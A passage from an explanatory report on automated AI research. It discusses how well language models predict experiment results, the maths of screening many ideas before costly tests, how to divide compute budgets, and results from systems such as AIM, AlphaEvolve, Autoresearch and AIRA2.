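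They measured accuracy by rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the ideas with the actual order. For comparison, they fitted ridge regression, a simple statistical method, to the same records and gave it no other information about machine learning.

| Setting | Past experiments in the prompt | Model without records | Ridge regression on the records | Model with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
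| OLMo3-100M | 320 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Diffusion | 536 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Math distillation | 180 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Code reinforcement learning | 34 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Inference optimization | 457 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Average | | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.77 |

On average, the simple method with records did better than a frontier model without them, and the model with records did much better than either. In the normal model, picking the best of 16 ideas by prediction alone, with an accuracy of 0.77, gains as much as testing about seven ideas without error and keeping the best. With an accuracy of 0.51, it gains as much as testing about three.

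Records from other settings also helped. The researchers gave the model 244 results from four pretraining settings and asked it about a fifth. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, though in two of the five settings the improvement was too small to distinguish from zero.

Here the model's own knowledge mattered more. A method that copies the results of the most similar past experiments scored only 0.36, because the same change can have different effects on different recipes. For example, it predicted that a variant of the Muon optimizer would help the Nanochat recipe, since most similar changes had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036 bits per byte, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Opus 5, without any records of past experiments, predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035.

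The researchers also tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. They divided the held-back experiments into groups of 16, used each method to choose three from each group, and compared the best of the three with the best of the 16. In code reinforcement learning, the shortfall was 4.2 percentage points for random choice, 2.2 for the model without records, and 0.8 for the model with records. Running three of these experiments takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, and running all 16 takes 6,500. Averaged over the five settings, records reduced the shortfall by 58%.

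In pretraining, there was less left to gain. On OLMo3-100M, records cut the average shortfall from 0.0028 to 0.0007 bits per byte. But the standard deviation across runs of the unchanged baseline was about 0.005, so a lab that ran each idea once could hardly detect the difference.

Finally, the researchers used experiments they had already run to simulate a longer research campaign on OLMo3-100M. In each of eight rounds, 16 new ideas arrived and the model chose three to test, having seen the results of its earlier choices. When it started with 244 records from the same setting, the best idea it had found by the end had a 15.8% higher gain than when it started with none. Starting with records from other settings raised the final gain by 11.6%.

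The comparison holds the number of tests at 24 but doesn't count the compute used to produce the records. At OLMo3-100M's average of 18 GPU-hours per experiment, the 24 tests take about 430 GPU-hours and the 244 records took about 4,400. A lab could have run all 128 ideas in the campaign in about 2,300 GPU-hours and found the best one directly. Records are worth having when they are left over from earlier work or when a lab can reuse them many times. A lab that has run thousands of experiments already has them if it kept the failures too.

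### Past records and extra reasoning

A lab can also use more inference compute on each prediction by letting the model reason for longer. When Wang and colleagues tried this on OLMo3-100M, raising the reasoning effort of Opus 5 from the lowest setting to the highest increased the rank correlation from 0.61 to 0.65. Keeping the lowest setting and adding past records increased it from 0.61 to 0.89.

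Records also mattered more than the choice of model. The rank correlations of 13 language models ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them.

Extra reasoning helped more in the Kaggle study, where the models had no records. Moving Opus 5.5 from the lowest to the highest effort raised its R² from 0.35 to 0.49. This corresponds to an increase in $r$ from 0.59 to 0.70, which raises the expected gain from selection by about 18%. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra improved by similar amounts, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed. It would be hard to get another 18% from the same model, because it was already at its highest setting.

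In these tests, results from earlier experiments improved predictions most. Those results take experiment compute to produce, which may limit how far inference can replace experiments.

Reinforcement learning, where the experiments take the most compute, is also one of the harder areas to predict. It had the lowest rank correlation with records in the table above, although the model had only 34 records to learn from. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests a related task, predicting how a training run will end from part of its learning curve. A small model trained on past runs generally did better than standard ways of extending the curve on pretraining and fine-tuning runs, but on reinforcement-learning runs it did worse than assuming that the curve would stay at its last value.

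### Screening inside an automated researcher

A prediction is useful to an automated researcher if it leads to better final results, so several groups have built predictors into working agents.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, first tested prediction on its own. They collected programs that agents had written for 26 Kaggle tasks and made 18,438 pairs of programs for the same task. They then gave a model each pair with a written description of the data and asked which program would score higher. The reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 61.5% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. When ranking five programs, the model put the best one first 31% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

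Real runs were not fully reliable either. An agent can't see the final test data, so it scores its programs on part of the training data. The program that scored better there also did better on the final test in only 72.2% of pairs. In the normal model, that corresponds to an accuracy of about $r$ = 0.64, and the language model's 61.5% corresponds to about 0.35. Both figures are somewhat higher than they would be across all pairs, because the researchers had removed those that were too close to call. By this measure, a prediction that takes seconds was a little over half as accurate on these tasks as a run that can take hours.

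Zheng and colleagues then built ForeAgent, which writes ten candidate programs at each step, has a model compare them, and runs only the selected one. On five tasks, it reached its best performance in a sixth of the time a standard agent took, and its final leaderboard standing was 6% better. The researchers ran each task only three times, and three of the five tasks had also been used in the earlier comparisons.

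Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, ran a larger test, with 20 tasks and ten runs of each. Their agent wrote 15 candidates at each step. They found that models were unreliable at predicting absolute scores, so their system compares candidates in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. This system raised the agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. The average rose to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments before choosing.

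To estimate an upper limit, Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 candidates at each step and kept the best, but counted only the time that one candidate took. This scored 0.748, adding only 0.064 to the score. Reading the candidates achieved about 42% of that gain, and reading plus pilot runs about 70%. Candidates that modify the same starting program may not differ enough for selection to matter much.

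In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to predict everything a program would print, including error messages and the final score. The training data was about 497,000 programs that agents had run on 17 Kaggle tasks. On new programs for the same tasks, the model's predicted output matched the real output 77.9% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the best of the much larger models they tested without this training.

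Much of this skill is in recognising broken code, since 52% of the programs in the training data crashed and another 7% ran out of time. Predicting a crash saves a run, but it is easier than predicting which of two working ideas is better. The model was also trained for these tasks. On three tasks left out of its training, its output matched 53.3% of the time, compared with 42.1% for the best larger model.

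The predictor raised the average position on the Kaggle leaderboards of an agent that wrote four candidates per step and ran one. The agent rose from the 45th percentile to between the 47th and the 52nd, depending on how it used the predictions, though the smaller gains are within the noise. When the agent also skipped runs whose results the predictor was confident about, it spent 30 to 40% less time running programs, and in most versions its results were no worse.

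### Choosing what to study

In all of these tests, someone else had set the goal and the score to improve, but researchers also have to decide which questions to ask. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language processing, each with its code. For each paper, a model proposed five small experiments inspired by it, set a threshold that each result had to pass, estimated the chance of passing, and ranked the experiments from most to least worth running. Every model did this once as a single agent and once as a team of agents.

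Two other agents then attempted all 415 proposed experiments, including the lowest-ranked ones, and completed 412. Researchers never test most of the ideas they reject, so this record is unusually complete. Three models judged the quality of the results.

The experiment an agent ranked first was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. The experiment it had listed first did about as well, trailing by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The two were the same experiment in 47% of cases. Kanke found little measurable benefit from having agents rank their lists.

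The agents' forecasts had some predictive value. Kanke scored them with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure), so lower is better. The agents scored 0.192, compared with 0.240 for always forecasting the pass rate on the other papers. A fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the five proposals did about as well as the agent that had read the code and searched the literature, so the extra inference spent on that research didn't measurably improve the forecasts. The average of six different models' forecasts scored slightly better than the agents, at 0.179.

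This study had no human researchers for comparison, and models judged the quality of the results. The agents also knew that all of their experiments would run, so they may have put less effort into ranking them than if the ranking had decided which ones ran.

People also find it hard to judge an idea from its description. In an earlier experiment, experts had rated a language model's research ideas higher than those of human researchers. To follow this up in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying out one randomly assigned idea without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. Other experts, who didn't know the source either, then reviewed the results.

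Before anyone carried out the ideas, the experts expected the model's to be more effective, rating them 6.0 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the model's ideas scored 4.1 and the human ideas still scored 4.8. The model's ideas scored slightly lower on every measure, but the differences weren't statistically significant when the researchers counted each idea once. In most cases, the scores before and after were only weakly related.

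Si and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, so their results don't show how good current models' ideas are. Their result about judging is more likely to last, because the judges who overrated the model's ideas were human experts reading proposals.

### Why accuracy varies so much

The model predicted best when asked how a specific change would affect a familiar setup and given the results of earlier changes to it. Many new ideas for such a setup are variations on old ones. On OLMo3-100M, just copying the results of the most similar past experiments gave a rank correlation of 0.78. There is no comparable record of past results for an open question about what to study next.

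Part of the difference may come from how the studies measured success. A training run returns a number that varies little between repeats, but reviewers judge the value of a research project, and they often disagree. Their random disagreement lowers the correlation even if the predictions are good. The studies also used models released at different times, so progress in the models probably explains some of the variation. Nobody has yet given the same models both kinds of question and measured their accuracy in the same way.

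Relying on past records works less well when the best ideas are unusual. A model that predicts from similar experiments has the least evidence about ideas that resemble nothing in the records, and if the quality of ideas has a heavy tail, some of those ideas could be worth far more than the rest. Kanke found signs of a bias against unusual ideas, since the models ranked obvious follow-up experiments higher. When models saw only the paper and the proposals, their first choice was on average less likely than a random pick to be an experiment that went beyond the paper in a non-obvious way.

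One remedy is to give uncertain ideas a bonus. Ko and colleagues gave a program a bonus when their model's prediction of whether it would run was uncertain. Their agent's average leaderboard position was the 45th percentile with the bonus and the 39th without it. This bonus is based on uncertainty about crashes, though, and it isn't clear that the same method would protect an unusual research idea.

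None of these studies tested predictions about models as large as those that leading labs train. Even a correct prediction of a small run can be wrong about the full test, because the small run itself can be. Suppose the prediction correlates with the small run's result at 0.77, and that result correlates with the full test at 0.8. If the prediction contains no other information about the full test, it correlates with the full test at 0.77 × 0.8, or about 0.62. Raising that figure would probably take records of large runs, which are the most expensive to collect.

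## How should a fixed budget be divided between proposing, screening and testing?

A lab that can predict results for about 40 cents an idea doesn't have to pick the ideas for its full tests at random. A model can propose far more ideas than the lab can afford to test, and the predictions can decide which ones get a test. If each idea costs $g$ to propose and $q$ to screen, and a full test costs $v$, then proposing $N$ ideas and testing $n$ of them uses a budget of

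$$B = N(g+q) + n\,v$$

Without a screen, every idea the lab paid for got a test, so $N$ and $n$ were the same number.

### Screening 10,000 ideas and testing 100

The budget example had 6,500 GPU-hours, enough for 100 full tests of 65 GPU-hours each. Suppose the lab has 10,000 ideas of normally distributed quality, a predictor whose scores correlate with true quality at $r$, and full tests that measure quality without error. Suppose also, for now, that proposing and screening use none of the budget.

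The lab keeps the 100 ideas with the highest predicted scores, the top 1%. The average score in the top 1% of a normal distribution is 2.67 standard deviations above the mean. Only a fraction $r$ of that advantage carries over to true quality, so the true quality of the ideas kept averages $2.67r$ standard deviations above the mean, or 1.87 if $r$ is 0.7.

The survivors also differ less from one another than the original ideas did. Their predictor scores have a variance of 0.097, compared with 1 for the whole pool. The predictor accounts for $r^2$ of the variance in true quality, and screening reduces that part to $0.097r^2$. The remaining $1-r^2$ is unchanged because the predictor doesn't capture it. The standard deviation of the survivors' true quality is therefore $\sqrt{1-0.903r^2}$, or 0.75 if $r$ is 0.7.

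Full tests then find the best of the 100 survivors, which is 2.51 of these smaller standard deviations above the survivors' average:

$$2.67\,r + 2.51\sqrt{1-0.903\,r^2}$$

| Predictor accuracy | Survivors' average | Survivors' spread | Best after 100 full tests | Compute saved in the training example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 0 | 1 | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 3.20 | 6.4% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 3.54 | 7.1% |
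| 0.7 | 1.87 | 0.75 | 3.74 | 7.5% |
| Full tests of all 10,000 | | | 3.85 | 7.7% |

The formula treats the survivors' quality as normally distributed, so its estimates are slightly too low for accurate predictors. At 0.7 the exact value is about 3.77.

Testing all 10,000 ideas would take 650,000 GPU-hours. Screening them with a predictor whose accuracy is 0.7 achieves 97% of the gain from testing them all, with a hundredth of the tests. Even a poor predictor, with an accuracy of 0.3, helps as much as cutting the compute for each full test almost ninefold. This weakens the claim that the compute needed for testing caps what a researcher can gain from ideas that take little compute to generate. The cap of 2.5 applies only when the lab knows nothing about an idea before fully testing it.

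Taking the cost of screening out of the budget changes little. At 40 cents each, 10,000 predictions cost $4,000, about the price of 20 full tests at $3 per GPU-hour. That leaves 80 of the 100 tests, and the best idea is then 3.73 standard deviations above average instead of 3.74.

Counting the compute used for proposals matters more. At the earlier example's 1 GPU-hour each, 10,000 proposals would exceed the whole budget. For $r = 0.7$, the best plan is about 4,000 ideas and 30 full tests, which reaches 3.46 and uses roughly 70% of the budget for inference. For $r = 0.3$, it is about 1,800 ideas and 69 tests, which reaches 2.9. If proposals took no compute, the 3.46 would rise to about 3.73, whereas without a screen the gain was only 0.007. A good predictor therefore makes it more useful to reduce the compute per proposal and less useful to reduce the compute per test. Once the predictor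 has an accuracy of 0.7, cutting the compute per test tenfold can add only about 0.1, because the best of the 10,000 ideas is 3.85 standard deviations above average.

### When a high accuracy doesn't help

The calculation assumes that the predictor ranks the top 1% of ideas as well as it ranks the rest, which a single correlation can't show. Suppose a predictor perfectly separates above-average ideas from below-average ones but gives no other information. Its correlation with true quality is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. But it gives 5,000 ideas the same top score, so the lab has to choose 100 of them at random. The best of those 100 averages 2.75, while the formula predicts about 3.8.

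A predictor that mostly recognises broken code or harmful changes is close to this case. Much of the skill measured in the previous section was of this kind, such as recognising programs that crashed and the deliberately bad ideas in the Kaggle study. A lab should measure a screen's accuracy among ideas that already look good before relying on it.

Screening can also discard the best ideas when they are unusual. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 ideas resemble nothing in the lab's records, and their quality varies three times as much as that of the others. With no evidence about them, the predictor gives them all average scores, so the screen discards every one. The lab still finds an idea of quality about 3.7, but the best of the unusual ideas averages 7.5. Reserving half the tests for unusual ideas would find one at about 6.7. This helps only if the lab can recognise which ideas its predictor has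 little evidence about, and if unusual ideas vary more. If they vary only as much as the others, the reserved tests lose the benefit of screening.

### Ten thousand ideas or a hundred

The calculation also assumes that all 10,000 ideas are different. If the generator writes 100 distinct ideas in 100 slightly different versions each, the best available idea averages only 2.51, however good the screen is.

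Screening can do worse than testing at random. The predictor gives near-copies nearly the same score, so the 100 highest scores all belong to the idea it ranks first, and the lab spends its whole budget testing that idea. The idea's expected quality at $r = 0.7$ is 1.76. Testing 100 of the 10,000 at random would cover about 63 distinct ideas and reach 2.33. The lab does best by grouping the copies first and testing one from each group. Screening is still useful after grouping, because testing the 20 most promising of the 100 groups reaches about 2.4 with a fifth of the compute.

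Similar ideas can still be worth having. Suppose the 10,000 ideas fall into 100 research directions. If the direction accounts for half of the variation in quality, the best idea is still about 3.7 standard deviations above average. If it accounts for 90%, the best idea is about 3.2 standard deviations above average. The loss from similarity becomes severe only when ideas within a direction are almost interchangeable, or when the predictor can't tell them apart.

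There is some evidence that agents do better when their ideas vary more. Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, analysed 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, which took 264,000 GPU-hours. They measured variety by counting the kinds of model each agent planned to train in its first five ideas. Agents using stronger language models planned 3.5 kinds on average, while those using weaker ones planned 2.8. On its own, this comparison is weak evidence that variety helps, since a stronger model may both propose more varied ideas and write better code.

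They therefore tested one language model, DeepSeek R1, in two agent designs on 22 tasks. When they told the agents to propose similar ideas, the share of tasks where the five ideas covered at most two kinds of model rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one design and 8.4 in the other. The new instructions also dropped a request to start with a simple idea and move on to more complex ones, so some of the loss may come from missing complex solutions rather than reduced variety.

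Other evidence is mixed. *FML-bench* (2025) found that among agents using the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better, but variety was not decisive when the agent stayed the same and the language model changed. *FML-bench* (2026), a later study under the same name, compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks and found no significant link between the variety of an agent's solutions and its final result. Agents that improved early and kept to a focused direction did better. Broad search tended to win on tasks where improvements were rare, while greedy search, which keeps building on the best solution so far, won where they were common. This fits the analysis by Choi and colleagues, in which covering more directions helps when few of them are good.

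Asking a model for bolder ideas may not make them more varied. In a study of product ideas, *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), an agent that repeatedly refined its ideas to make them bolder scored 0.575 on a diversity scale where higher means more varied. The score was 0.739 when a person picked the problem and the agent proposed the solution, and people working without AI scored higher still. Automated research systems may also lean towards safe proposals. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) compared several idea generators and found that those built into end-to-end research systems produced the most feasible ideas. One of them, The AI Scientist running on GPT-5.4, also produced the least original ideas.

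Developers can train or prompt for variety. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model whose proposals covered more types of research, raising a coverage score from 0.738 to 0.943, equivalent to about 1.4 more types out of seven. *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation* (2025) got more diverse ideas by using more agents, longer discussions and more varied personas, but only GPT-4 judged their quality. Both papers' results are for written proposals, so they don't show whether more variety leads to better experimental results.

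Adding a second language model helps less when it fails on the same problems as the first. Iyengar found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly fail on the same mathematics problems, with solve rates that correlate at 0.80. Mixing the two added 1.6 percentage points to the success rate, compared with the 5 points it would have added if their failures were independent.

### Testing in stages

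A lab can run experiments that fall between a 40-cent prediction and a 65-GPU-hour test in size. Successive halving, a common method for tuning machine-learning models, gives every candidate a little compute, drops the worse half, doubles the compute for each of the rest and repeats. Each round uses about the same total compute, because half as many candidates each get twice as much.

Dropping nine tenths of the ideas each round works the same way. A budget of 6,500 GPU-hours split evenly over three rounds would be enough for short runs of about 3,300 ideas at 0.65 GPU-hours each, longer runs of the best 330 at 6.5 each, and full tests of the best 33. If the short runs have an accuracy of 0.5, the longer ones 0.8, and their errors are independent, the winner is about 3.4 standard deviations above average. This doesn't count the compute for proposing 3,300 ideas, but it also doesn't use a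 language model as a screen, and the model's predictions could serve as an extra round at the start.

The rounds can begin with a check that takes a few seconds, before even a short training run. More than half of the programs in the collection that Ko and colleagues used crashed, so this check can remove many candidates.

Staged testing discards ideas whose benefits appear only in longer or larger runs. An optimizer that overtakes its rival late in training, or a change that helps only large models, is likely to fail the first round no matter how often the round is repeated. A lab can estimate how often this happens by fully testing a few randomly chosen ideas that failed early rounds.

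How strictly a lab should screen depends on how many candidates it has. Iyengar studied an agent that writes fixes for software bugs and a model that estimates the chance that each fix is correct. With one attempt per bug, rejecting every fix rated below 0.5 lowered the share of bugs resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter threw out correct fixes and there were no other attempts to replace them. The best policy was no filter with one attempt, a lenient filter with two, and a stricter filter with four or more.

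### Repeating a test or trying a new idea

When a full test is noisy, a lab has to choose between repeating it on the same idea and using the compute to test a different one. The table shows the expected true quality of the idea the lab selects under three ways of allocating 100 tests, assuming normally distributed ideas and independent noise.

| Accuracy of one test | 100 ideas, once each | 50 ideas, twice each | 25 ideas, four times each |
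|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 2.13 | 1.91 |
| 0.7 | 1.76 | 1.82 | 1.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.42 | 1.49 |

With a budget of 100 tests, repeating each test helps only when the accuracy falls below about 0.78. But repeating every test equally is wasteful, because one test is enough to rule out most ideas. At an accuracy of 0.5, testing 60 ideas once and then the best ten four more times each uses the same 100 tests, and the winner averages about 1.7.

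These results assume a thin tail. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies the same choice for companies that test website changes on a random sample of users. A company has many ideas but a limited number of users, and the more users it assigns to an idea, the more accurately it measures the effect. It then adopts every idea it expects to help.

Their answer depends on the tail index $\alpha$, the same exponent as $\beta$ in the Pareto distribution earlier, so a small $\alpha$ means a heavy tail. Their 2018 draft, *A/B Testing*, explains the result with a rough argument. Suppose a company tests each idea on $n$ users, which gives a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and adopts only ideas that look at least five standard errors better than nothing. It will then catch almost every idea whose true effect is above seven standard errors. The value of those ideas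 is

$$\int_{7\sigma/\sqrt{n}}^{\infty} x \cdot x^{-(\alpha+1)}\,dx \;\propto\; n^{(\alpha-1)/2}$$

If $\alpha$ is 2, the value of a test grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so spreading the same users over four times as many ideas halves the value of each test but doubles the total. If $\alpha$ is 4, the value grows as $n^{1.5}$, and the same split cuts the value of each test to an eighth and halves the total. When $\alpha$ is below 3, a company with few users should run a small test of every idea, because even a crude test reveals the huge successes that make up most of the total value. When $\alpha$ is above 3, the company should run large tests on a few ideas, because small tests are too noisy to change its decisions.

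Azevedo and colleagues estimated a tail index between 1 and 2 from about 1,505 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing. *The inequality of A/B testing*, a newsletter article by marketingbs, quotes their figure that the top 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of past gains. The average Bing test used about 20 million users, which their draft describes as unnecessarily large. The draft also suggests dropping Bing's pre-test filter, which would allow 20% more experiments.

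That advice conflicts with the case for screening. It makes sense at Bing because engineers there had found they were poor at judging ideas in advance. A screen with an accuracy near zero only removes ideas at random, and when the value of ideas has a heavy tail, that occasionally discards a very large success.

Applying the result to machine learning needs care. A company can adopt every website change that works, and the model adds up their benefits, whereas the calculations above keep only the best idea. Training tricks fall in between, since labs can combine them but the combined gain is usually smaller than the sum of the separate gains. Testing a website change on fewer users only adds noise, while shrinking a training run can also change which idea is better. The limited evidence on machine-learning ideas suggests a thinner tail than Bing's, and Azevedo and colleagues warn against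 applying their estimates to other settings.

### Planning the division from a pilot

The best division of the budget depends on $r$, noise and redundancy, so a lab has to measure these three quantities before it can plan. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, does this for repeated sampling. It starts from a pilot, typically 8 to 64 answers to each of a set of problems, with a record of which answers are correct and what the verifier decided about each. From the pilot it estimates how difficulty varies, how often the verifier errs, and how much the verifier's mistakes overlap. It then calculates the expected success of each possible plan within the budget and picks the best. A plan includes choices such as which models to use, how many answers to sample and how many times to check each one.

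Iyengar measured regret, the gap in percentage points between a plan's success rate and that of the best plan in hindsight, on problems that weren't in the pilot. In every setting, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best plan, and sometimes within 0.02. Every fixed rule lost 2.5 points or more in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because a small budget didn't cover even one answer from it. SPLIT instead got three answers from a smaller model. Using one check per answer was nearly ideal on MATH-500 but lost 2.6 points on GPQA, and using nine checks was never the best choice.

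SPLIT does well even though its forecasts are often wrong. In one MATH comparison, the largest error in predicted success averaged 11.1 points but the regret was 0.54, because an error that affects all plans equally doesn't change their ranking. Ignoring the overlap between mistakes changed the ranking and multiplied regret by 1.2 to 4.8.

Iyengar also tried adjusting the plan during the run. Once the verifier accepts an answer, more samples can't raise the chance of success on that problem, so the system can stop there and use the remaining samples on unsolved ones. This raised success by 0.56 points on a set of programming problems, most of which no model ever solved.

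A research lab would need much more compute for such a pilot. SPLIT's labels came from published datasets, but labeling a research idea requires a full test. Testing 32 ideas at 65 GPU-hours each would take 2,080 GPU-hours, about a third of the example budget, and an accuracy estimate of 0.7 would still have a standard error of about 0.09. Old experiments can supply the labels if the lab recorded its predictions. The pilot's tests also aren't wasted, since one of the tested ideas may turn out to be the best.

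### Dividing the budget during the search

AIM, the Google system from Choi and colleagues, makes these decisions as it goes. A language model sorts the whole pool of ideas, tested and untested, into groups. It uses the results so far to rank the groups and the untested ideas within each group, then picks some of the highest-ranked ideas and some less certain ones to test next. The system also decides how many ideas to test at once, since testing fewer at a time gives it more chances to learn from the results. In one run on choosing training data for a language model, it had tested 8 of the 33 ideas in its pool by the third round. The idea it then picked as most promising scored 0.119, while a lower-ranked idea from the same group scored 0.377 and tied the best result so far.

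Choi and colleagues compared AIM with other research agents on ten tasks, running each three times with the same language model and the same limits on experiments and time. On the five tasks that involved speeding up standard programs, AIM averaged 67.0%, compared with 65.4% for the strongest rival, ScientistOne. On the five longer tasks, which involved training models or writing code for graphics chips, it averaged 55.8% to ScientistOne's 50.9%. AIM had the best score on seven of the ten tasks. It lost by the most on data selection, scoring 61.8% to the 82.7% of AdaEvolve, which keeps modifying its best program. Choi and colleagues suspect that making many small adjustments to one recipe works better on this task than searching for new approaches.

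On a task of speeding up attention, a core operation in language models, AIM scored 90.5% and ScientistOne 86.2%. Choi and colleagues removed parts of AIM one at a time. Removing the grouping and ranking of ideas lowered the score most, by 4.6 points. Replacing the part that decides how many ideas to test at once with a fixed schedule of five rounds of five ideas lowered the score to 88.1%. Removing the check that the code implements the intended idea lowered it to 87.6%. Without this check, an idea can receive the score of a different idea.

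AIM's rankings of the groups correlated with their later results at about 0.71 on average, and the correlation generally improved after the first rounds. Ranking groups that already include some tested ideas is easier than ranking new ideas, so this figure is not directly comparable to the accuracy of a screen.

AIM also uses a lot of inference. On the attention task, a run took about 90 million input tokens, compared with under 1 million for a simpler agent that searches over programs directly. On the five longer tasks, which allowed at most 60 experiments, it used 360 to 630 million, or at least 6 million per experiment. These totals include both choosing ideas and writing and debugging the code, which Choi and colleagues don't report separately.

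## What have automated researchers achieved with cheap tests, and with costly ones?

AIM's tasks all came with a score that a program could compute, as do most of the tasks on which automated researchers have clearly succeeded. Computing one score takes a fraction of a second for some of these tasks and many GPU-hours for others. A few projects have had no agreed score.

### Tests that take seconds

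FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, is a simple version of the loop. A language model writes short programs, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best go into the next prompt as examples. One task was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points on a special kind of grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the previous best had 496. The search tested on the order of a million programs, which was practical because a computer can check a set of points exactly and quickly.

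AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, uses stronger models, edits whole programs and can use tests that take hours. DeepMind reported that it needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known since 1969. It also made an operation used in training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened training by about 1%. Mathematicians including Terence Tao later tried it on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer on most of them and improved on it in several.

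Anthropic gives its models code that trains a small language model and asks them to make it run faster. The company reports that the best speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times within a year. A timer measures this almost without error, so the rise comes mainly from better models. But the result depends partly on how slow the starting code was, and running the same training faster is different from finding a better way to train.

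*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) groups AlphaEvolve with eleven other benchmarks and experiments in which a fixed procedure scores the result. That group includes most of the successes described below.

### Tests that take minutes or hours

Autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, has an agent edit the training code of a small language model. Each version trains for five minutes, and the agent keeps the change if the loss falls. Karpathy reported that an agent tried about 700 changes to his own recipe in two days and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The agent found the changes on a smaller model, and they also worked on a larger one. Seven hundred five-minute runs on one GPU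 take about 58 GPU-hours, less than the average experiment in the collection of 2,653 described earlier.

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, followed up on the finding that a model's ideas often disappoint when people carry them out. They built a system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and returns the score to the model, which then proposes more ideas. In the pretraining task, testing each idea meant training a 124-million-parameter model for 25 minutes on eight H100 chips, or about 3.3 GPU-hours. Three language models each proposed 800 ideas over ten rounds. Testing 800 ideas takes up to 2,700 GPU-hours, which costs about $8,000 at $3 an hour.

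The best agent recipe, from Claude Opus 4.5, cut the time to reach the target loss from the starting code's 35.9 minutes to 19.7, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Human competitors on a public leaderboard, who had been improving on each other's entries since 2024, had cut it to 2.1 minutes by December 2025, a speed-up of about 17 times.

The other task was to improve a reinforcement-learning method that teaches a small model mathematics. Each language model produced 500 ideas, and each idea got one GPU. The best idea, which simplified the standard method and tuned its settings, reached 69.4% accuracy, against 48.0% for the starting code and 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that set the same assignment. The lead over the student means little, because both figures are the best of many noisy scores.

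Si and colleagues also compared their search, which builds on earlier results, with sampling many ideas at once and keeping the best. With GPT-5 proposing the ideas, both methods started at about the same level, but the search was clearly ahead after 160 ideas and after 240. However, only Opus 4.5 kept improving over the ten rounds.

Si and colleagues then trained a language model to propose better ideas, with the experimental results as its reward. In the pretraining task, the average idea improved but the best idea in each batch did not. By the end of training, 119 of the 128 proposals in a batch were one of two simple changes, compared with 51 at the start. In the formula $\mu + s\,m_n$, training raised the average $\mu$ but reduced the spread $s$. They did not test whether any of the winning ideas help larger models or work on other data.

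AIRA2, the Meta system that runs experiments on eight GPUs at once, provides more direct evidence of what extra tests achieve. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran it on 30 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench and measured its average position on the human leaderboards, where 100 is first place. They also tested versions of the system with one part removed. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points.

| Version | Language model | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
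|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | Gemini 3.1 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| Full system, 8 GPUs | Gemini 3.0 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 GPUs | Gemini 3.0 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 1 GPU | Gemini 3.0 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 8 GPUs, each attempt starts from scratch | Gemini 3.0 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| 8 GPUs, agents score their own work | Gemini 3.0 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Going from one GPU to four raised the position by about 14 points, but going from four to eight made no measurable difference. Agents that started every attempt from scratch learned nothing from one attempt to the next, so with eight GPUs they did only about as well in 72 hours as agents that built on their earlier solutions with one GPU.

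Changing the language model helped more than adding time. With Gemini 3.1, the system did better after 192 GPU-hours per competition than it did with Gemini 3.0 after 576. Some of that gain may come from the model remembering solutions, since winning Kaggle solutions are public and a newer model may have seen more of them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues say they can't easily separate reasoning from recall on this benchmark.

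### Was it overfitting or noise?

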